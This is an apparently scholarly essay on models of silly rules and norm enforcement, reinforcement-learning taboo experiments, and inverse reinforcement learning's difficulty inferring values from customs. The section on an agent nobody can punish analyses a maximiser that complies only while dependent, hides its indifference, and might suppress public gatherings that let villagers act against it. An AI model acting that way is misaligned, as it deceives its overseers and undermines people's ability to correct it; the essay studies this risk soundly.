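Their model has two types of group member, *punishers*, who always punish a violation they witness, and *non-punishers*, who never do. An important rule protects somebody, like a rule against taking a neighbour's food, while a silly rule, like the one about feathers, doesn't. In each round:

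1. Every member decides whether to stay in the group or leave for a safe payoff of 0.
2. Those who stay meet in random pairs, and chance decides whether an important or a silly rule applies to the meeting.
3. Punishers pay a small cost *c* to show that they are punishers.
4. Chance makes one of the pair the potential victim and the other the bystander.
5. An outsider, whom the researchers call a scofflaw, obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
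6. If the rule is important, the victim gains *R* when the scofflaw obeys and loses *R* when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, she gains and loses nothing.

The bystander matters because the researchers assume that a victim can't punish effectively without help. If a share *θ* of members are punishers and *R* is 1, a victim under an important rule can expect a payoff of *θ* − (1 − *θ*) = 2*θ* − 1. If we leave out the cost of signalling, people should therefore stay if more than half are punishers.

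They don't know the share, so each member starts with a rough estimate and revises it after seeing each bystander. If she has counted *α* punishers and *β* non-punishers, including some imaginary ones that represent her initial belief, her estimate is *α*/(*α* + *β*). Someone who leaves sees no more bystanders, so she never has reason to return, even if she left only because she had been unlucky.

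A silly rule, meaning one with no direct benefit, lets a person see how another bystander responds without risking something important, such as a meal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the share of meetings that fall under silly rules the *density*, *d*. In their model, silly meetings add to the important ones instead of replacing them. At a density of 0.9, there are about nine silly meetings for every important one.

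This creates a technical problem. The members discount the future, so that with a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, a reward at the next meeting counts for 90% as much as the same reward now. Nine extra meetings would push the next important one further away and make it seem less valuable, although the silly meetings are supposed to fit into the same stretch of time. The researchers correct for this by using a different discount factor at each density:

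$$\gamma_d = 1 - (1-d)(1-\gamma)$$

For *d* = 0.9 and *γ* = 0.9, this gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Discounting at 0.99 over ten meetings reduces a reward to about 90% of its value, roughly the same as discounting at 0.9 over one meeting. The expected total from important meetings therefore stays the same. If an important meeting is worth 0.2 on average, all future ones are worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 in total when there are no silly rules. With silly rules, only a tenth of meetings are important, and the total is 0.1 × 0.2/(1 − 0.99), which is also 2. Any advantage of a dense group must then come from what its members learn.

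### The value of knowing who enforces the rules

Suppose Ana thinks it equally likely that 60% or 40% of her group are punishers. Staying for good is worth 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. If she knew the truth, she would stay only in the first case, so her expected value would be 0.5 × 2 = 1. If she had to decide at once, both staying and leaving would have an expected value of 0. Learning the truth would therefore be worth 1, which decision theorists call the *value of perfect information*. This value is smaller if she can stay for a while and watch, but she may lose some food while watching.

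Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the value of perfect information tends to zero as *d* tends to 1, provided that signalling is free. Their proof uses a simple strategy in which a member watches

$$\tau(d) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-d}}$$

meetings and then decides once and for all. Since a share 1 − *d* of the meetings are important, she can expect √(1 − *d*) important ones in that time. At a density of 0.99, she watches 10 meetings, of which 0.1 are important on average. At 0.9999, she watches 100, of which only 0.01 are important. As the density approaches 1, she sees more and more bystanders and runs less and less risk. In the limit, she chooses as well as someone who knew the share of punishers from the start. The best possible strategy must do at least as well as this one, so there is nothing left to gain from perfect information.

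The proof doesn't imply that a real village should keep adding rules. Even if each silly meeting reduces a punisher's payoff by only a small amount *c*, adding more of them would eventually lose her more than she could gain from the important ones.

### What happened in the simulations

To see how the costs and benefits balance, the researchers simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members for each combination of settings, with *R* set to 1.

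They began with stable groups in which 60% of members were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of it, as if each member had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Silly rules did only harm in these groups because members had little left to learn. The denser a group's silly rules were, the more likely it was to shrink or collapse. At a signalling cost of 0.02, the densest groups collapsed quickly while the least dense kept their size. An important meeting is worth 0.2 to a victim in these groups, and a punisher who signals at ten meetings cancels out that benefit with a total cost of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2.

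In the next simulation, 60% of members were still punishers, but a shock had made everyone unsure of that share. The researchers represented this by replacing the 30 and 20 imaginary observations with 1.2 and 0.8. The initial estimate is 0.6 in both cases, but meeting a single non-punisher lowers it to 0.59 before the shock and 0.40 after it. After the shock, people could therefore leave a group worth staying in because of a few unlucky meetings.

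Silly rules helped when the burden of signalling was low enough. About 75% of groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after 250 timesteps, with 50 members on average. Each timestep allows one important meeting per member, so at this density members had been through about 2,500 meetings in total. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised, if they survived at all. But survival is a weak measure of success here, because the researchers counted a group as surviving if it had two members left. Even the dense groups lost many people who would have done better to stay.

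Finally, the researchers lowered the actual share of punishers to 40%, so members could expect to lose by staying. With a signalling cost of 0.0005, most groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few timesteps, while groups with fewer took much longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the quick collapse as a success, because people stopped wasting effort on a group that no longer protected them.

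These results depend on the strong assumption that whoever enforces a silly rule will also enforce an important one. In a real village, a man who mocks people for wearing bright feathers may ignore it when his cousin steals food. If his mockery is unrelated to how he responds to theft, seeing it a hundred times will not help people decide whether to stay. A weaker correlation than the one assumed would still provide some information, but people would need more observations.

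The model also leaves out the burden on people who have to follow the rule. The scofflaws are not group members, so any trouble they have obeying a silly rule doesn't count against the group's welfare. This omission matters little for a rule about feathers, but a great deal for one that bars some people from an occupation or a marriage. The simulations therefore support silly rules that impose little burden, and a rule that is easy to enforce can still be hard on the people who must live under it.

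### Learning to punish

In the silly-rules model, everyone already knows how to recognise and punish violations. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when agents have to learn these skills from scratch. They published the work in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*.

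Groups of eight agents learned by reinforcement while moving around a grid and eating berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, reducing the value of each later berry to 1 point. By then an agent had eaten many other things, so it was very hard to trace the harm to the pink berries. A cook faces much the same problem with manioc that will make her ill ten years later.

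An agent could also fire a beam at another agent, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some populations the pink berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not, and anyone who hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In other populations a harmless berry was taboo as well. The remaining populations had no taboos. The researchers trained 15 populations under each set of rules.

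The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and they learned in stages. They first stopped shooting at agents who had done nothing wrong, then got better at catching those who had broken the taboo, and only after that began to leave the taboo berries alone.

The harmless taboo sped this up. At first the agents broke more rules, because there were more to break, and this gave them more practice at punishing. Later they ate fewer taboo berries in total than the agents with one taboo, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden, and they spent less time poisoned. Köster and colleagues explain this by a difference between enforcing rules and complying with them. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so practice on one rule helps with enforcing the others, whereas complying requires learning what each rule forbids.

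The researchers checked this in two ways. Among the populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). The researchers also tested single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents that were quicker to punish early on were again more likely to avoid the poisonous berry later. In populations with both taboos, the two correlations were weaker, at about −0.5, and fell just short of statistical significance.

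Avoiding poison didn't always make a group better off, because each successful punishment still lowered the group's total score by 20 points. When the researchers divided training into ten periods and corrected for making ten comparisons, the groups with the extra taboo had significantly higher total scores in only two periods, both in the middle of training. The advantage had disappeared by the end, and Köster and colleagues suggest that the continuing burden of a useless rule may be one reason.

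An earlier version, *Silly Rules Improve the Capacity of Agents to Learn Stable Enforcement* (2020), also varied the setting. The extra taboo tended to help more when there were more kinds of berry or when the poison took longer to act, though the pattern was uneven. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into shooting at innocent agents, but no population with both taboos did.

The experiment makes it plausible that a pointless rule could help a group learn to enforce a vital one. It doesn't show where rules come from or why anybody enforces them, because the researchers chose the taboos and rewarded the agents for punishing offenders. They also gave offenders the same visible mark whichever taboo they had broken, so agents could easily apply what they learned from enforcing one taboo to the other. People may not need much practice because they can talk. For example, a Fijian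 grandmother can explain which fish are forbidden and tell everyone who ate one.

### What a maximiser should do

A hyper-rational agent in a group like these can apply Boyd and Richerson's condition for obeying an enforced rule, as long as it counts everything it would lose by a violation, including future help. Let *c* be what the agent loses by following a silly rule, *e* the probability that others react to a violation, and *L* what it loses if they do. It should comply when *eL* is greater than *c*. Suppose *c* is 1, *e* is 0.3, and the agent would lose 1 from the villagers' mockery and another 9 from their refusal to work with it. Then *L* is 10 and *eL* is 3, so the agent should comply, and dismissing the rule as meaningless would be a mistake by its own standards.

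A maximiser with no attachment to the rule would not have the same reason to follow it in private. Like the scofflaws in the silly-rules model, it would obey only when the bystander is a punisher. It could also leave enforcement to its neighbours, since in a group of 100 its own willingness to punish adds very little to what others know about the group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that members have fixed types, so their simulations don't show whether a population of maximisers would keep producing punishers. On that question they refer to research by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in which people signal that they will punish, and those who don't can't take advantage of those who do.

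### An agent that nobody can punish

The agent has less reason to comply as it needs the group less. If mockery no longer affects it and the villagers' help is worth only 2, then *eL* is 0.6, which is less than the 1 it would lose by following the rule, so it should ignore the rule.

The berry experiment has the same structure. An agent gains at most 4 points from eating a taboo berry and loses 35 if another agent punishes it with a beam, so even a 12% chance of punishment should be enough to deter it. Köster and colleagues note that their agents learn to comply only if the group has learned to punish reliably. If the beam did an agent no harm, nothing would deter it from eating the harmless berry, but this is inferred from the payoffs because the experiment didn't include such an agent.

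The other agents learned about the poison by being punished, and those without punishment never learned about it. An agent immune to punishment would have to get this information some other way. This would be a serious problem for a newcomer to an unfamiliar place, but not for an agent that could analyse the berries itself.

An agent may also be stronger than any one villager but weaker than the whole village. Each villager might be willing to confront it only if the rest did too, which is Ana and Ben's problem on a larger scale. Chwe argues that rallies and public ceremonies can help people act against an authority as well as support it, and observes that censors usually crack down hardest on public communication. A powerful maximiser that understood this would have a reason to suppress public ceremonies, and might try to stop the village from gathering in the square while leaving private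 customs alone.

Even an agent that the whole village couldn't punish may depend on the village indirectly. The profit-seeking florist needs people to keep holding funerals and to trust one another enough to run a town. But this gives the florist a reason to support only the customs that contribute to its profit, and it loses that reason if it finds a better market elsewhere.

Uncertainty about punishment can delay the point at which an agent abandons a custom. Suppose the agent believes it is beyond punishment but allows a 5% chance that it is wrong. If it is wrong, breaking the rule would reduce its payoff by 100, so the expected loss is 5. Following the rule reduces its payoff by only 1, so it should keep doing so until it has reduced the chance that it is wrong to below 1%. Until then, it would behave just like an agent that valued the custom for its own sake, and the villagers couldn't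 tell the two apart by watching. Years of good conduct while an agent depends on the villagers are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once it no longer depends on them.

If an agent needs neither the villagers' goodwill nor anything they produce, the benefits of cooperation give it no reason to keep their customs. To have a reason, it would have to care about the customs themselves or about the people who keep them.

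### When many machines ignore silly rules

A single agent that skips a silly rule hardly affects what people know about their group, but a large number of such agents might. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether adding many machines that ignore silly rules, like self-driving cars on a road full of human drivers, would have the same effect as reducing the number of silly rules. They leave the question for future research, but based on their model, the answer seems to depend on whether people know which bystanders are machines.

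Suppose a quarter of a group's members are machines that always enforce important rules and never enforce silly ones. Of the humans, 60% are punishers. Someone then enforces an important rule in 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 = 70% of cases, but a silly rule in only 45%. At a density of 0.9, a member who counts every bystander alike will see enforcement at

$$0.9 \times 0.45 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.475$$

of meetings. This is below one half, so she will eventually leave. Yet an important meeting is now worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to a victim, twice as much as before the machines arrived. By helping only with the rules that protect people, the machines have made the group safer and convinced its members that it is falling apart.

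The harm is much smaller if people can recognise the machines and disregard them when a silly rule is at stake. For each important meeting there are nine silly ones, and between six and seven of those would still have a human bystander, which is like lowering the density of silly rules from 0.9 to about 0.87. If nine members in ten were machines, the density would in effect fall to about 0.47, but the machines would then be doing most of the enforcing, so what the humans were willing to do would matter less.

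Having machines enforce the silly rules as well would raise enforcement rates, but people would not necessarily learn anything from it. A machine programmed to enforce a ban on bright feathers gives no indication of whether the villagers would stop a thief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wonder whether rules that robots learn and enforce would become fixed and lose some of their value as signals. A village might keep seeing perfect enforcement of a custom its people had stopped caring about, and so miss the early warning that led the dense groups to break up in time.

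A demanding observance such as a fast can reveal commitment because an uncommitted person finds it too unpleasant to be worthwhile. A machine doesn't get hungry, so it could keep every fast whatever it intended to do afterwards. Group members who wanted to know whether they could rely on it would have to ask for something that was a sacrifice for a machine.

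## What goes wrong when values are inferred from customary behaviour

A machine that watches villagers keep their fasts can't tell from that alone what they value, just as the villagers can't tell why a machine keeps the same fasts just by watching it. The standard method for learning values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies the rewards and the machine works out how to act, whereas in IRL the machine starts with someone's actions and infers the rewards that would best explain them.

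Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with methods that economists developed separately for much the same purpose. Researchers in both fields list the states a person can be in, the actions open to her in each, how likely each action is to lead to each new state, the reward for each action, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. They assume she is trying to get as much reward as she can over time, then search for rewards under which her choices would make sense.

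Someone who only wanted to copy her could record what she does in each state and ignore rewards, but that record wouldn't cover new situations. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so researchers had little evidence of what Danes do when the tax is low. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then used those preferences to simulate the effects of lower taxes. In the largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

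In both cases, the researchers had a good idea beforehand of what might matter to people. With a custom, people may care about something the researcher hasn't thought of.

### The Boltzmann model of choice

People don't always choose the option that is best for them, so IRL needs a model of how their choices depart from the best ones. One of the most common is the *Boltzmann model*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*βQ*):

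$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

*Q*(*s*,*a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*. It includes the immediate reward and the discounted rewards the person can expect afterwards. The number *β* represents how rational the researcher assumes she is. If *β* is 0, she picks at random. The larger it is, the more reliably she picks the better option, and if it is negative, she tends to pick the worse one.

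When there are only two options, *a* and *b*, the formula simplifies to

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = \beta\,\big(Q(a) - Q(b)\big)$$

### A washing rite

A hypothetical woman washes her hands before every meal, either plainly or by a traditional rite. The rite takes more time and water, an added burden of 2 units. Her hands look equally clean either way. She performs the rite 95% of the time.

An engineer who counts only clean hands, time and water would value the rite 2 below the plain method. The woman washing her hands chooses the rite with odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. To fit her behaviour, −2*β* must equal the natural logarithm of 19, which is 2.94, so *β* is about −1.47. On this reading, she wants to save time and water but reliably chooses the method that uses more of both.

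If the engineer doesn't allow *β* to be negative, the best fit is 0, because any positive value would put the probability of the rite below one half. The model then treats her washing as noise and predicts that she performs the rite half the time. This is badly wrong, but no permitted value of *β* fits better. A household robot that acted on this conclusion would treat washing her hands the quick way as harmless.

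The engineer could instead set *β* to 1 and conclude that he has overlooked something. The rite must then be worth 2.94 more to her than the plain method even after its extra cost, so it must have an added value of 2 + 2.94 = 4.94. This fits her behaviour exactly. But so do other pairs of numbers, because the added value *v* depends on *β*:

$$v = 2 + \frac{2.94}{\beta}$$

If the nearest well dried up and the rite then cost her 4 more than the plain method, the engineer could learn more from what she did next. The table shows what each fit predicts.

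| *β* | Added value of the rite | Rites when the extra cost is 2 | Rites when the extra cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.47 | 0 | 95% | 99.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 7.89 | 95% | 87% |
| 1 | 4.94 | 95% | 72% |
| 2 | 3.47 | 95% | 26% |

If *β* is negative, she should perform the rite more often as it becomes more burdensome. If she performs it less often instead, the engineer can reject that reading and roughly estimate *β* from the size of the drop.

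Economists interpret the randomness in this model differently. They assume, as Rawat and Rust explain, that people always choose what is best for them, but partly for reasons the researcher can't see. On some days the woman may be in a hurry or have a sore wrist, which could explain the 5% of meals when she washes plainly. But these hidden reasons have to average out to zero for each option. If a reason favours the rite at every meal, the engineer must therefore add it to the rewards instead of treating it as noise.

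### Three reasons behind the same number

The engineer can't tell from an added value of 4.94 why the woman values the rite. She may love it for its own sake, or she may fear that her neighbours would shame her if they caught her washing plainly. If they would notice half the time and their scorn would be a loss of 9.89 to her, her expected loss from washing plainly is 4.94. Or she may believe that the rite protects her from an illness, a benefit the engineer can't see by looking at her hands.

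While she stays in the same village under the same conditions, all three explanations predict the same behaviour. By watching her for ten more years, the engineer could estimate the added value of 4.94 more accurately, but he still wouldn't know what it consists of. To find out, he needs to observe her somewhere one of the reasons no longer applies. Without any added value, the rite is worth 2 less than the plain method, and with *β* at 1 she would perform it only 12% of the time.

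| Why she values the rite | At home, alone | After moving to a town with clean water where nobody knows the rite | At home with neighbours present, once the illness has disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves it | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| She fears her neighbours | 12% | 12% | 95% |
| She believes it prevents illness | 95% | 12% | 12% |

If she keeps performing the rite in the new town, love is the best explanation. If she gives it up, the engineer still has to find out whether she feared her neighbours or the illness, which he could do by observing her when she is alone at home. Her reasons may also be mixed. If she performs the rite half the time when alone, it must be worth exactly its extra cost of 2 to her in private, so the remaining 2.94 comes from the neighbours.

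These observations would be hard to make in practice. A woman with a camera in her kitchen is still being watched. Even when she is alone, she may feel ashamed of washing without the rite, so a rite that began as a way to avoid scorn could continue in private. Someone who moves away may give up a rite she loved if it only meant something when she did it with her sisters. Another emigrant who never much cared for the rite may take it up because she misses home.

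The last column also assumes that she knows the illness has disappeared. With manioc, a custom may protect people from a danger none of them has noticed. A benefit that nobody believes in can't influence anyone's choice, so it would not be part of the 4.94, and people would behave the same way if it disappeared. The engineer would need a doctor to discover it, however well he understood what the woman wanted.

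A robot that offers to take over the washing needs to know which explanation is right. If she loves the rite, it should leave her to it. If she fears her neighbours, she might welcome a quick wash behind a closed door. If she is worried about illness, she should be happy with any equally effective method, such as soap.

### Why simplicity cannot separate values from irrationality

The engineer assumed that the Boltzmann model correctly describes how she chooses, and that neither *β* nor her love of the rite changed when the well dried up. It would be safer to infer both her values and her irrationality from her behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine can't do this, even by looking for the simplest explanation.

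We can explain a person's behaviour with a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns her rewards into actions, including all her biases. Even a machine that knew what she would do in every possible state couldn't rule out any reward function, because for each one, some planner would turn those rewards into her actual behaviour.

Three of these explanations are particularly crude. To simplify, say that the woman always performs the rite:

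- She wants nothing at all, and performs the rite regardless.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she is perfectly rational.
- At every moment she wants to avoid what she is doing, and she always picks the worst option.

The engineer's fits with *β* at 0 and −1.47 were milder versions of the first and third explanations.

A preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the crude explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program that contains her planner and her rewards can generate her behaviour with a few extra lines, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates her behaviour. Each crude explanation adds only a few lines to that shortest program, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

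An explanation that most people would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify what mistakes she makes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present the claim that reasonable explanations are longer as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. Their proofs also depend on describing everything in a sensible programming language, because in a contrived one the right explanation could be the shortest.

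Reversing both the planner and the rewards produces the same behaviour and barely changes the program's length. A machine that looked only for simplicity would therefore have no reason to conclude that the woman loves the rite rather than that she hates it and always acts against her own wishes. If it acted on the wrong conclusion, it could do great harm. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the machine does, it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst one possible.

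Seeing her in more situations might not help either. When the well dries up and she performs the rite less often, someone who assumes she always does exactly what she wants will conclude that she now wants to perform it less often.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. But people infer one another's wishes every day and often agree about them, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. One example, that people don't systematically act against their own wishes, would be enough to exclude the view that she hates the rite. So their result is a problem for a machine that makes no assumptions about how people choose, but IRL researchers always make some.

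### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

Assumptions about how people choose help only if they are accurate enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors different models of choice can contain without leading to wrong conclusions about values.

The Boltzmann model still ranks actions correctly with a wrong value of *β*, as long as both the assumed and the real value are positive. If the woman's *β* is really 2 and the engineer assumes 1, he will think the rite is worth 2.94 more to her than the plain method, when it is only worth 1.47 more, but he will still rank the two methods correctly. More generally, a learner that uses the Boltzmann model will identify the best action if the person takes each action at least sometimes and the best one most often. A learner that assumes people always choose optimally can't tolerate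 any error in that assumption.

These guarantees apply only to the environment in which the learner observed the behaviour. When the extra cost of the rite rises to 4, the engineer who assumes that *β* is 1 expects her to perform it 72% of the time, but she does so only 26% of the time. The guarantees also don't cover someone who would rather wash plainly but performs the rite out of habit, because what she does most often isn't what is best for her.

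With a wrong discount factor, all of the standard models infer the wrong values. Suppose the woman performs the rite to avoid an illness that would strike in ten years. If a reward next year is worth 90% as much to her as the same reward now, the illness must be worth −14 on the day it strikes to explain the added value of 4.94. If next year's reward is worth only 80% as much, the illness must be worth −46. An engineer who assumed 90% when the truth was 80% would predict that she would refuse a medicine that cured the illness immediately but was itself worth −20 to her, when she would gladly take it.

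The models also give wrong results when they rely on mistaken beliefs about how the world works. If an engineer wrongly believes that a washing rite and washing with soap have the same effect on a woman's health, he would probably conclude that she loves the rite itself. His robot might then prevent soap from replacing the rite, even though soap is all she wants.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that any error in the discount factor or in the model of the world, however small, can make the learned rewards almost unrelated to the true ones. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. The learned rewards can be at least 0.5 away from the true ones. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had thought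 that a small error in the discount factor would probably do only a little damage.

A small error in the observed behaviour can do even more damage. With *β* at 1, the woman performs the rite 50.5% of the time if she prefers it by 0.02, and 49.5% of the time if she prefers the plain method by the same amount. An engineer who mismeasures this rate by one percentage point could get her preference backwards.

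These theorems describe the worst case and don't show how large the errors usually are. The woman performs the rite 95% of the time, and recording 94% or 96% by mistake would change the added value only to 4.75 or 5.18. Other research is more encouraging about the usual size of errors. A longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of choice led to large errors in the learned rewards, but better models reduced them. It also mentions a finding by Freedman and colleagues (2020) that misjudging which options a person has can be catastrophic. Such a misjudgement could easily happen with a custom, since a woman who has never heard of the plain method isn't rejecting it.

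### Modest assumptions and other kinds of evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their result is a reason for despair. They hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. Skalse and Abate suggest narrowing the possible rewards in advance and combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of data.

One way to narrow them down is to fix the value of one action and measure the others against it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops a general version of this method. The engineer did something similar when he took the extra cost of the rite as given. This assumption lets him derive a definite number from her behaviour, but he still can't tell whether the number represents love, fear or a belief about illness.

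Researchers can also model people's limitations in more detail. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists several studies in which modelling a person's uncertainty or mistakes improved the learned rewards, but all of them assume that the person's behaviour stays the same over time. This assumption is doubtful for customs, because people have to learn them. If a young wife who has just joined the village performs the rite 60% of the time, the engineer would estimate its added value to her as 2.41. She may care about it as much as anyone but still forget the steps. Or she may care little now and treasure it in thirty years, like Xunzi's villager at the wine ceremony.

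Another approach is to ask people what they would do in other circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, tested this with simulated people playing the ultimatum game. One player demands a share of 1,000 units of money, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Each simulated player's demand is a weighted average of what her own values recommend and what she thinks others expect:

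$$d = w\,d_{\text{values}} + (1-w)\,d_{\text{norm}}$$

A player who demands 600 may think that 600 is right and ignore everyone else, so that *w* is 1. Or the player may think that 500 is right, believe that others expect 700, and give the two equal weight. A machine could tell these cases apart by asking what the player would demand if others expected 800. In the first case the answer would still be 600, but in the second it would be 650. This is much like asking the woman how she would wash if she were alone.

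Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues found that counterfactual questions made the machine's estimates more certain, and that it needed fewer questions than extra rounds of play. But the simulated players answered using the same formula that the machine used to interpret them, so its model of how they choose couldn't be wrong. The formula describes real people only roughly. In the first round, simulated players demanded 558 on average and real people 562, but by the tenth round the averages were 647 and 584. Real people may also not know the answers to such questions, as the varied explanations that brahmins gave Staal suggest, or may be too embarrassed to give them.

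*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method that may require less self-knowledge. Someone showing a robot how to do a task may attend closely to one feature and neglect another, so the method assigns each feature its own *β*. Where *β* is close to 0, the demonstrations contain almost no information about what the person wants for that feature. The robot then says what it thinks she prefers, which prompts her to correct it with another demonstration. If a washing robot said that it didn't matter which hand came first, the woman could show it that the order does matter, without having to know why. This could help the robot learn which parts of a custom matter to her, although it would still have to find out whether they matter for her own sake or the neighbours'.

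### An attempt to learn a group's values

In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn from two groups of real people. They argue that no single moral code suits every culture and an AI system should pick up the values of the community it works in, as a child does.

They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks work in adjoining kitchens, and each has 60 seconds to deliver as many bowls of onion soup as possible. In the first round, the participant controlled a cook whose onions were close to the stove. A computer controlled the other cook, who had to walk further for each onion and called for help along the way. The participant could leave an onion for the other cook on a bridge between the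 kitchens, but this took time away from making their own soup.

Oliveira and colleagues predicted that the Latino participants would share more, citing research that describes Latino Americans as more collectivist. In the first round, the Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, compared with 0.14 for the White participants.

The researchers then cut the first round into 2,958 short sequences, each beginning when a participant picked up an onion and ending when she put it in her pot or on the bridge. Only 476 ended at the bridge. They trained one reward function on each group's sequences and two more for comparison: one on behaviour in which the cook always shared, and one on behaviour in which the cook never did. They measured how altruistic each reward function was by dividing the average reward along a path that led to sharing by the average reward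 along a path that led to cooking.

This ratio was highest for the cook who always shared, followed by the Latino participants, the White participants and the cook who never shared. The Latino group's reward function also put a higher value on having an onion on the bridge. The researchers then rearranged the players, onions and counters into six new kitchens, and in some of them sharing took more steps than cooking. Without further training, the ratio was higher for the Latino group's reward function in all six.

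So the method recovered a difference that was present in the data and applied it to slightly different kitchens. But the researchers helped a good deal by choosing which features of the game the rewards could depend on, such as whether there was an onion on the bridge and whether the other cook was holding one. They also adjusted their choices after seeing how the training went. An engineer who already knew which features of the washing rite might matter would have solved much of the problem.

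The learned rewards also don't show why people shared. A participant may have wanted to help the other cook, taken the call for help as an instruction, or worried about what the researchers would think. In the second round, participants switched to the harder kitchen, where half had a partner who shared onions and half had one who didn't. When they returned to the easier kitchen for the third round, those who had been helped shared significantly more than before, while the others hardly changed. This suggests that people's sharing also depended on how someone had just treated them, which none of the features recorded.

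Calling these rewards the values of two cultures is also a stretch. The two groups overlapped a great deal. If their scores followed a bell curve, a difference of this size would mean that a randomly chosen Latino participant shared more than a randomly chosen White participant only about 61% of the time. Gender, age, race and political views together explained 8% of the variation in sharing, and the difference between men and women was twice as large as that between the two groups. The group difference was statistically significant only in the first round. Oliveira and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that it covered only two groups and one very limited kind of altruism.

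The same team published a journal version, *Culturally-attuned AI*, in December 2025. Its subtitle replaces "human value systems" with the narrower "altruistic cultural values", which fits the experiment better.

Because the machine learned from each group's average behaviour, it also could not learn what the members expected of one another. An average of 0.24 onions per soup could come from a group in which everyone shares about one onion for every four soups, or from one in which about a quarter of the players share one for every soup and the rest share none. In either case, the average would not show whether the players thought it was wrong to keep all of one's onions.

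## Learning customs as shared rules

Averaging a group's choices mixes what each member wants with what the members expect of one another. A machine could assume that people pursue their own desires within shared norms, and infer those norms separately from the desires. If forty women in a village all wash by the same slow ritual but differ in almost all their other preferences, one shared rule explains the ritual more simply than forty separate preferences for it.

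Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that learn this way.

### Norms as functions

The agents live in a *Markov game*, in which several agents act at the same time, their actions change the state of the world, and each receives its own reward. Oldenburg and Tan also give each agent beliefs about which norms nearly everyone follows, and a penalty for breaking those norms. They call the result a *norm-augmented Markov game*.

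A norm *ν* is a function that takes the history of an agent's actions and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it broke the norm. The function needs the history because whether an act is allowed can depend on what came before. For example, a customer may leave a shop with a loaf of bread only if she has paid for it.

A norm is either a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition forbids certain actions if they would have a specified result. For example, an agent must not move to a square that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps.

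The agent's own desires stay in its ordinary reward *R*, and the norms enter as an expected cost:

$$R' = R - \sum_{\nu} P(\nu)\,C(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

*P*(*ν*) is the probability the agent gives to the norm, *C*(*ν*) is what the agent would lose by breaking it, and *h* is the history. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and the agent would lose 2 by breaking a rule against taking other people's apples. If the agent is 90% sure of the rule, it values taking the apple at 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and leaves it alone. If it is only 30% sure, it values taking the apple at 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 and takes it.

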